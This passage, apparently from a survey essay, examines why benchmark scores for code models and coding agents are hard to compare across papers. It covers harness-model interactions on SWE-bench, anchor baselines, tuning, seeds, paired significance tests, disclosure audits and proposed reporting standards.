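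For coding agents, the ranking can depend on the combination of harness and model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analyzed the published task-by-task results of 254 submissions to SWE-bench without running any models. It compared two harnesses, Agentless and one from the company EPAM, on SWE-bench Verified. One harness did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other with GPT-4o, and the gap between the harnesses shifted by 15.1 points from one model to the other. A sound test of both harnesses with only one of these models could still lead a team to recommend the wrong harness for the other.

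In six of the nine such comparisons, the gap between two harnesses depended significantly on the model. The teams chose their own models and harnesses, so part of the effect may come from how much work they put into each combination. A harness can also change over time. EPAM submitted its agent three times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

### Expecting a gap of the same size

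A model can keep its lead while the size of that lead changes greatly. The clearest example is the experiment from the previous section with ten runs per setup. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tests three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved, with each model at its recommended settings.

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
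|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4 | 23.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4 | 34.4 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5 | 34.9 |

Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32.1 points in nano-agent but by only 0.5 points in R2E-Gym, which is less than the usual variation between runs. DeepSWE-preview was trained in R2E-Gym, while none of the models were trained in nano-agent, a minimal harness that Bjarnason's team wrote. Nano-agent also allowed up to 500 tool calls per task, compared with 100 in R2E-Gym.

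Some gaps between models change less with the number of candidates. GraphCodeBERT's lead over CodeBERT was about the same with the full candidate pool as with 1,000 candidates, but it was far larger on AdvTest, the version with hidden names.

### Expecting A to be better in use

Researchers seldom check whether the model with the higher score helps programmers more. Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024), in *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, reviewed 56 papers on models that predict or locate bugs, all from leading software engineering conferences. Only one of the papers involved developers in its evaluation.

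When people do judge the output, they may disagree with the metric, as they did about GPT-4 Turbo's code summaries.

Scores are most reliable as a guide to performance in practice when the test resembles the intended use, so Nie and colleagues want researchers to state that use in each paper before choosing a split.

### Linking papers through an anchor baseline

Researchers often try to compare results across papers through an anchor baseline, a published model that a new paper runs again under its own protocol. If model X beats the baseline by 5 points in one paper and model Y beats the same baseline by 10 points in another, Y is not necessarily 5 points better than X, because the two papers may use different protocols.

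That conclusion assumes that a score is the sum of two parts, one for the model and one for the protocol:

score = model + protocol

If this is true, subtracting the baseline's score removes the protocol part. The difference between 10 and 5 then depends only on the models. But if some protocols favour some models, the sum needs a third part:

score = model + protocol + interaction of model and protocol

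The interaction does not cancel, because it differs from model to model. The next table completes the invented example, with brackets around the scores that neither paper measured.

| Model | First paper's protocol | Second paper's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 40 |
| X | 25 | (54) |
| Y | (22) | 50 |

X beats Y by 3 points under the first protocol and by 4 under the second. Comparing each model's lead over the baseline in its own paper gives the wrong order, because Y's paper uses the second protocol, which widens the gaps between models. From the first protocol to the second, X's lead over the baseline grows from 5 points to 14, and Y's from 2 to 10. Comparing percentage improvements wrongly suggests a tie, since both models improve on the baseline by 25 percent in their own papers.

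The same thing could have happened with the models in Bjarnason's experiment. Suppose one paper had tested DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, another had tested Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym, and both had used Qwen3-32B as the baseline. DeepSWE-preview would have looked better, because it would have gained 15.0 points over the baseline and Devstral-2 only 11.0. If the papers had swapped harnesses, Devstral-2 would have looked better, with a gain of 47.1 points compared with 10.5 for DeepSWE-preview.

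Liu and colleagues fitted the simple sum to the scores of 20 combinations of harness and model, and it explained 98.9 percent of the variation. This is weak evidence for the sum, because with ten harnesses and seven models the formula has 16 adjustable values for 20 scores and would fit almost any data well. Their tests of single comparisons are better evidence, and these mostly found interactions.

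An anchor also has to be the same model in both papers. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), many software engineering researchers had to write their own versions of older models because the originals were not public. This may explain part of the reversal between CodeNN and Deepcom in summarization, where Ensheng Shi's team had to rebuild Deepcom. Publishing the new model's code does not solve this if the baselines' code is missing. Mukhtar and colleagues found working code repositories for 36 of the 56 papers they studied, and three-quarters of those repositories lacked the code for the baselines.

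A baseline that appears in two papers is useful for checking whether their protocols match. When Ensheng Shi's team reran the Transformer from Ahmad's team, its score came within a point of the published one, so the two protocols were probably close. An exact match is weaker evidence, because the second team may have copied the score instead of rerunning the model.

With two anchors, a reader can also check whether the gap between them is the same in both papers, as the simple sum assumes. In Bjarnason's experiment, DeepSWE-preview leads Qwen3-32B by 15.0 points in one harness and 10.5 in the other, so a reader who saw both figures would know not to rely on the simple sum.

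### Baselines with less tuning than the new model

Even within one paper, one model may score higher than another because more effort went into tuning it. Most models have hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training, such as network size or learning speed. Developers tune a model by trying several values for these settings and keeping the best.

In Mukhtar's review, 73 percent of the papers discuss tuning the new model, but 78 percent do not mention tuning the baselines. None of the papers reports the best settings found for a baseline. Some teams may have tuned their baselines without reporting it, which Mukhtar and colleagues find surprising because tuning several models on several datasets can take days or weeks.

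Tuning can change the result of a comparison. *Easy over Hard* (2017) describes a software engineering task on which a support-vector machine, an older and simpler kind of model, performed competitively with deep learning after tuning. Few papers would have discovered this, since only 10.1 percent of the deep learning papers surveyed in *Old but Gold* (2021) both tuned hyperparameters seriously and compared their results with earlier methods that did not use deep learning.

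The benefit of tuning also depends on the protocol. *Contrasting the Hyperparameter Tuning Impact Across Software Defect Prediction Scenarios* (2025) tested 28 learning algorithms on 53 datasets. Tuning helped more when the training and test data came from the same version of a program than when they came from different versions, and its effect varied more on small datasets.

Some gains from tuning are due to luck. Suppose a team tries ten equally good settings, and chance alone makes their test scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the ten will score about 2.3 points above the average. If the team reports that score and runs the baseline once, the new model will lead by about 2.3 points even if it is no better than the baseline. Choosing the settings on a validation set prevents this. About a third of the papers in Mukhtar's review describe a single split into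 training and test data, with no validation set.

The studies behind the seven cases handled tuning differently. Ensheng Shi's team adjusted the network size, learning rate and training time so that each model did well on each dataset. Nie and colleagues kept the settings from the original papers, although their training set was much smaller than the one code2vec was built for. Tuning might therefore have changed the result of their comparison between code2vec and code2seq.

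### A shared flaw that favours one kind of model

Testing all models on the same data is still unfair if a flaw in the data helps some models more than others. Duplicates, for example, favour larger models. Allamanis therefore recommends including a baseline that only memorizes, such as one that returns the answer for the most similar training example. If this baseline does suspiciously well compared with ordinary models, the test set probably overlaps with the training data.

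A shared harness can have the same effect. A paper that used only R2E-Gym would report Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview as equal, and all its scores would come from one protocol.

### Few random seeds and small test sets

A number called the random seed determines the random choices in training a neural network, such as its starting weights and the order of the training examples. Steenhoek and colleagues trained nine vulnerability detectors three times each on one fixed split of Devign, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of F1 was 2.9 points on average, ranging from 0.78 for Code2Vec to 7.33 for ReGVD.

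If two equally good models both have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, single runs of them will differ by more than 4 points about a third of the time. In the team's reproduction, the eight detectors that researchers usually test on Devign had F1 scores between 52 and 59, and four of them tied at 59, so several could have come first if each had been run only once.

The individual predictions changed more than the scores. On average, a detector gave different answers in different runs for 34.9 percent of the test functions. Many of these changes cancel out in the overall score.

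Language models that work as agents vary from run to run even without new training. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a team needs to detect a given improvement. If scores have a standard deviation σ between runs and the true gap is Δ, each model needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

runs. The factor 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of finding a real gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in their experiment, a gap of 2 points takes 9 runs and a gap of 1 point takes 36. A gap of 10 points can show up in a single run.

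Differences between repeated runs were a problem before coding agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an experiment that fine-tuned one language model 2,100 times, changing only the seed, and found substantial differences in the results.

Chance affects scores more on small test sets. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems. On a set of 30 problems, where one answer is worth 3.3 points, scores varied by up to 15 points. Coding benchmarks of that size would have the same problem. Liu estimates that a benchmark with 50 tasks can reliably detect only gaps of about 23 points, and one with 500 tasks can detect gaps of about 8 points. These figures assume that each model attempts a different set of tasks. When two models attempt the same tasks, researchers can use a more sensitive statistical test.

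### Paired tests

A paired test compares two models task by task instead of comparing only their totals. McNemar's test, the usual choice for yes-or-no results, uses only the tasks that exactly one model solved. If the models are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to have been solved by either one. The test calculates the probability, called the p-value, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one under that assumption. Researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

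Suppose model A solves 350 of 500 tasks and model B solves 335. The result of the test depends on how much their solutions overlap:

| Overlap | Only A solves | Only B solves | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same tasks | 20 | 5 | 0.004 |
| More varied tasks | 65 | 50 | 0.19 |

In both rows, A leads by 15 tasks, or 3 points. The lead is convincing in the first row, but chance could easily explain it in the second. A reader who sees only the two scores cannot tell which row applies.

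*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a paired test typically needs less than half as many questions as an unpaired one. Even paired tests often cannot distinguish between models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small for a paired test to detect reliably.

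Liu and colleagues applied McNemar's test to the 30 best submissions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in July 2026. The submissions date from 2023 to 2025, so they do not include the newest models. None of the 29 pairs of adjacent submissions differed significantly. In a typical adjacent pair, there were 61 tasks that only one of the two submissions solved, but their totals differed by just one task. With that much disagreement, a significant difference would require a lead of about 15 tasks. Submissions further apart in the ranking often did differ significantly. Of all 435 pairs, 194 did, though only 41 still did after a correction for the number of tests.

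Results were clearer on the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks. The 24 submissions solved between 0.2 and 52.6 percent of them, and 14 of the 23 pairs of submissions ranked next to each other differed significantly.

A paired test shows whether a lead would probably hold on similar tasks, but not whether it would hold if the team ran the models again. It also assumes that the test examples are independent, which the pairs in BigCloneBench are not. A result that is not significant doesn't prove that two models are equally good, because the test set may be too small.

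Few papers report any such test. In Mukhtar's review, only 8 of the 56 did.

### When a flawed shared test is still useful

A fixed test set with known flaws can still rank models correctly if the flaws affect them alike. Suppose that 100 of 500 tasks are impossible because of faulty tests, and that model A solves 300 of the other 400 while model B solves 280. A leads by 4 percentage points on the full list and by 5 on the 400 sound tasks. McNemar's test gives the same result in both cases, because it ignores tasks that both models fail.

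Tasks that are too easy also do not help distinguish submissions. The ten best submissions in Liu's study all solved the same 285 tasks on SWE-bench Verified. When Liu's team rescored the top 30 on only the 209 tasks that separated the top 20, the spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. But removing the easy tasks added no information, and still no two submissions next to each other in the ranking differed significantly.

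A serious flaw in a dataset can leave the ranking of models unchanged. Removing the copied test methods from TL-CodeSum sharply lowered every score, but all five models kept their order on BLEU-CN.

*DeltaSelect* (2026) uses this principle to make testing cheaper. It selects a fixed set of tasks from a coding benchmark so that developers can compare a changed agent with the old version. Its score is valid only for that comparison on those tasks and does not measure general programming ability.

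A fixed test works best for comparing two versions of one system, which usually share strengths and weaknesses. R2E-Gym would be a reasonable fixed test for a new version of DeepSWE-preview, which was trained there, but a poor way to choose between DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, which solves nearly twice as many tasks in the other harness.

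## What papers could report so that scores can be compared

To compare scores from two papers, a reader has to know the evaluation protocol behind each, and researchers often leave parts of it out. Mukhtar and colleagues reviewed 56 fault-prediction papers in 2024 and found that 36 described their preprocessing. Researchers also shared the processed data for 24 of those 36 papers. For the other 12, anyone who wants the same data has to rebuild it from the description. Seventeen teams used their own datasets, and only one of them published its dataset.

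### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. The two teams had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime. The two researchers spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's repository and still could not tell whether the scores were comparable.

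This led them to write an audit schema with five fields:

- benchmark identity: the version, the task subset and the version of the grading code
- harness: its version, the system prompt, the tools, the stopping rule and the software environment
- inference settings: the model, the sampling settings, the number of attempts per task and the date of the run
- cost: tokens, time or money
- failures: how many tasks failed for each kind of reason

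A single auditor read the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones without agents, along with each paper's public repository. The auditor scored every field 1 (disclosed), 0.5 (partly disclosed) or 0 (absent). A paper's overall score is the average across the fields that apply to it.

| Field | Eight agent benchmarks | Four older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
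| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | does not apply |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The average for agent benchmarks is lower because none of the eight agent papers reports cost, and because their information about versions, subsets and failures is vaguer. Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that the harness field lowers the average, but this is wrong by their own figures, since the average without that field would be 0.36.

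None of the eight papers identifies its software environment exactly. Several name a Docker image (a packaged copy of the environment) by a tag such as "latest", which the image's owner can later attach to a different image. A digest, a code computed from the image's contents, always refers to the same image.

The audit is small, and some scores depend on judgment. SWE-bench prompted the models directly, so it got 0 for its harness. If the auditor had marked that field as not applicable, SWE-bench's overall score would have risen from 0.20 to 0.25. Good documentation by a benchmark's makers does not ensure that later scores are comparable. MBPP has the highest score of the twelve, 0.88, yet later teams have tested models on at least five different MBPP task lists.

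*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) checked 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 for problems such as missing code, unclear licences and missing version numbers. Only 13.3 percent of the papers had no problems. The version of the data, model or software was not clearly identified in 32.2 percent, and 199 papers left out the exact prompts.

### What researchers propose

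For data, Siddiq and colleagues recommend a permanent identifier for each dataset version and a script that turns the raw data into the test data. A script can give different results after a software update, so it helps to publish the resulting files too, with a hash of each so that readers can check whether their copy has changed. It also helps to report the number of examples left after each filter, so that readers can spot a mismatch without running anything.

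Allamanis published lists of the duplicate files he found in ten datasets, so that later teams can remove the same ones. He also released his detector, which compared 112,000 JavaScript files in five hours on a 16-core machine. Teams that use another method need to report its rule and threshold, because different rules led to very different duplicate rates for Devign. Allamanis also recommends a memorizing baseline, which can be a simple nearest-neighbour search.

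To understand a split, readers need to know the intended use, which Nie and colleagues ask researchers to state, and the split key. The split key is the unit that always stays on one side of the split, such as a function, a file or a project.

Ensheng Shi and colleagues ask researchers to state the level and smoothing method used for each BLEU score. Because of the NLTK bugs, papers should also state the version of the scoring library. The team published a toolbox with six BLEU versions, 16 preprocessing combinations, 12 datasets and its own implementations of baselines whose code was not public.

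For agents, Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that the harness write its settings to a small manifest file at the end of each run. Every disclosure failure they found was an omission, not a false statement, so they expect automatic recording to help more than stricter peer review. They published patches of about 30 lines each that add this to two open-source harnesses. A leaderboard could accept the file with each submission and show which fields a team had left empty.

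*Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a format for recording evaluation results from papers, leaderboards or the logs of test software. It has fields for who ran the test, the model, its settings and how the metric was computed, and teams can add individual outputs if they have them. If two papers used the same tasks and both provide individual outputs, a reader can run a paired statistical test without running either model.

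*Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) proposes a minimum reporting list, with a reason for each item. The list includes the repository version, the claim about how people will use the system, the exact model and date, the prompts and the random seeds. Authors may mark an item as not applicable but may not omit it. Reviewers can then judge whether a gain comes from the model or from something else, such as the harness, a larger budget or human help.

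When a team cleans a dataset, its new scores can't be compared with older ones unless it also reports results on the old version. It can test its new model and at least one published baseline under both the old and new protocols, though the baseline's results don't allow an exact conversion between the two sets of scores.

### A completed record for a code-search paper

Suppose a team tests its new code-search model on the Python part of CodeSearchNet. The team starts from the version that GraphCodeBERT filtered, then cleans the data further. The starting counts, the candidate pool and CodeBERT's published score of 0.672 are real, and the rest of the example is invented.

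| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Searching projects that the model has not seen |
| Dataset | CodeSearchNet Python, GraphCodeBERT's filtered version, archived copy with hash |
| Examples at the start (training / validation / test) | 251,820 / 13,914 / 14,918 |
| After removing queries with web markup | 247,310 / 13,655 / 14,630 |
| After removing duplicates | 239,870 / 13,601 / 14,630 |
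| Duplicate rule | Jaccard similarity of names and literals above 0.8 (sets) and 0.7 (multisets); for functions with fewer than 20 identifiers, exact match without spaces |
| Which copy to delete | The training copy if there is one, otherwise the validation copy; never the test copy |
| Split key | Project |
| Candidate pool | The same 43,827 functions for every query, including those whose own queries the team removed |
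| Input limits | 256 tokens of code, 128 tokens of query |
| Metric | MRR over all ranks, with ties counted against the model; script version 1.2 |
| Tuning | 20 settings for each trained model, chosen on the validation set |
| Seeds | 1 to 5; scores are averages |
| Intervals | 95 percent, from resampling whole test projects 10,000 times |
| Published files | Function identifiers for each set and the pool, filter scripts, and the right function's rank for each query and seed |

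The team resamples whole projects because functions from one project resemble each other. Treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

It then reports results under both protocols, the old one with the original data and the new one with the cleaned data. The nearest-neighbour baseline finds the training query most similar to the test query and ranks the candidates by their similarity to that training query's function.

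| Model | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.214 | 0.127 |
| CodeBERT, published score | 0.672 | |
| CodeBERT, run by the team | 0.670 | 0.661 |
| New model | 0.731 | 0.712 |
| New model's lead over CodeBERT (interval) | 0.061 (0.051 to 0.071) | 0.051 (0.041 to 0.061) |

The team's CodeBERT score is within 0.002 of the published one, so the team has probably reproduced the old protocol correctly. The memorizing baseline loses 41 percent of its score on the cleaned data, which suggests that duplicates had raised its score. The new model loses more than CodeBERT does, but it keeps most of its lead.

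Now suppose a rival paper reports 0.720 under the old protocol. The new model scored 0.731 under that protocol, so it did better. Without the old-protocol column, a reader might compare 0.720 with the new model's 0.712 and conclude the opposite. If the rival paper also includes hashes, a reader can check that both models searched the same functions.

If someone later finds 500 faulty queries, anyone can also drop them from the published ranks and recompute every model's MRR in seconds. A change to the training data would still require retraining the models.

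### Costs and objections

Rerunning baselines costs money. Angermeir and colleagues paid about $30 to $40 per study to repeat four studies of OpenAI's models 30 times each. A fifth study, on translating code between languages, cost about $30 for a single run of only part of its experiments, and they stopped after 15 runs. Agent benchmarks are more expensive. Moghadasi and Ghaderi put a full run of a benchmark such as SWE-bench at thousands of dollars per model, which explains why some teams test only a subset. Given these costs, it makes sense to rerun one or two well-chosen baselines instead of a whole table, and to publish every output so that others don't have to pay to generate it again.

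Sometimes the old model is no longer available. At least four of the 18 studies that Angermeir's team tried to repeat had used models that OpenAI had since withdrawn. One of them tested whether extra information in the prompt improves code summaries. Most of its experiments used a withdrawn model, so the team could repeat only the part that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, possibly in a newer version. The extra information still helped slightly for Java, but it now lowered the scores for Python and PHP. A change of model version can therefore reverse a paper's conclusion.

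Siddiq and colleagues recommend that researchers who use a closed model record its exact version, the date and the settings, save sample requests and replies, and include at least one open model. The open model can serve as a reference point when the closed one is no longer available. The checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is more lenient. As reprinted in *FindStatBench* (2026), it accepts limited access to a closed model if other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

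Licences can prevent a team from publishing its data. Of the 640 papers Siddiq's team checked, 35.9 percent had access or legal problems, such as missing licences or dependence on a commercial service. A team that is not allowed to redistribute code can publish project names, commit identifiers, a hash of each function and the scripts that rebuild the dataset. The scripts cannot retrieve projects that their owners have deleted, but another team can still use the hashes to confirm that it has the same functions.

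Publishing a test set makes exact comparisons possible, but the answers can then leak into the training data of later models. SWE-bench Pro and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* therefore keep some or most of their tasks private. Outsiders cannot check those private tasks for faults, as OpenAI did with the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Developers could publish a hash of the hidden task list when they launch a benchmark and the list itself when they retire it, which would at least prove that the tasks had not changed.

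Cleaning can also leave a benchmark with several versions. TL-CodeSum now has four different test sets, and each team that removed examples had sensible reasons. Reporting scores on both the old and new versions reduces the confusion but adds work. A team that changes only the test set can score each trained model on both versions. If the training set changes too, as in the code-search example, each model must be trained on both versions, so two models with five seeds each need 20 training runs instead of 10.

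### Whether shared tools, leaderboards and reviews have helped

Shared scoring code makes scores comparable even when the code is wrong. Everyone who used the same faulty release of NLTK got BLEU scores that were inflated in the same way. A team that writes its own scorer risks errors that nobody else shares, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found with SWE-bench Lite. Ensheng Shi's team released its toolbox with its paper, so the paper contains no evidence on whether later teams used the toolbox or reported more consistent scores.

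Some hosted platforms run the models themselves. *Codabench* (Xu, Escalera and colleagues, 2021) describes a free platform where organizers supply the data, the hidden answers and the scoring program. Participants can submit code, which the platform runs in the same environment for everyone, and this removes many of the differences between papers. The paper claims that the platform guarantees full reproducibility, but organizers identify the environment by a Docker name and tag, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi count as only partial disclosure. The paper also reports 130 users and 2,500 submissions, but these figures measure use rather than reproducibility. Leaderboards that collect scores from papers lack this control over how models are run, and HyperAI's, for example, mixes scores from two CodeSearchNet tests.

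In artifact review, volunteers check a paper's code and data and can award badges such as "Available" or "Reusable". About a year after two software engineering conferences in 2024, Angermeir and colleagues examined papers with the "Reusable" badge. Half did not meet the badge's requirements because their files were incomplete, did not run or lacked instructions. The team could not tell whether the reviewers had been too lenient or the software had stopped working.

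The percentages below, for papers with and without badges, are calculated from Siddiq and colleagues' counts for 2025.

| Papers from 2025 | Number | Code missing or incomplete | Versions missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a badge | 34 | 21% | 50% |
| Without a badge | 135 | 34% | 39% |

Papers with badges more often have working code, but they are no better at stating versions, which matter most for comparing scores. With only 34 badged papers, either result could be due to chance. Careful authors may also be more likely to apply for a badge, so the review may not be why their code works more often.

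On the NeurIPS checklist, reprinted in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), authors are asked for the exact command and environment behind each result, but they may answer "No" to the question about sharing code and data. Reuel and colleagues object that checklists take a lot of effort, make teams repeat each other's work and produce separate documents instead of comparable records. They built an online reporting layer on top of existing collections of results. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short standard summary for each evaluation, though the format is still preliminary.

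There are signs of progress, but it is hard to credit them to any one measure. Mukhtar and colleagues cite a survey of 147 papers in which 50 percent of those from AI conferences had good reproduction packages, compared with 30 percent of those from software engineering conferences. Several AI conferences had introduced checklists by then, but the two fields also differ in other ways. The share of papers with missing or incomplete code in the Siddiq data fell from 44 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, but nearly all the papers from 2024 on came from three top conferences, so the earlier and later groups are not directly comparable. Version problems grew from 12.5 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025.

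Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, argue that conferences adopted code checks without evidence that they work. Their main example is word2vec, a widely used method for turning words into vectors. Its published code did not do what the paper described, and nobody documented the mismatch for six years. They suspect that researchers would have noticed sooner if they had been forced to rebuild the method from the paper. Their argument concerns whether a finding is true, but for comparing scores, shared code remains the safer choice, although a scoring script also needs an occasional independent check. They ask conferences to open tracks for research on reproducibility itself, such as whether a checklist or a badge changes what researchers report.
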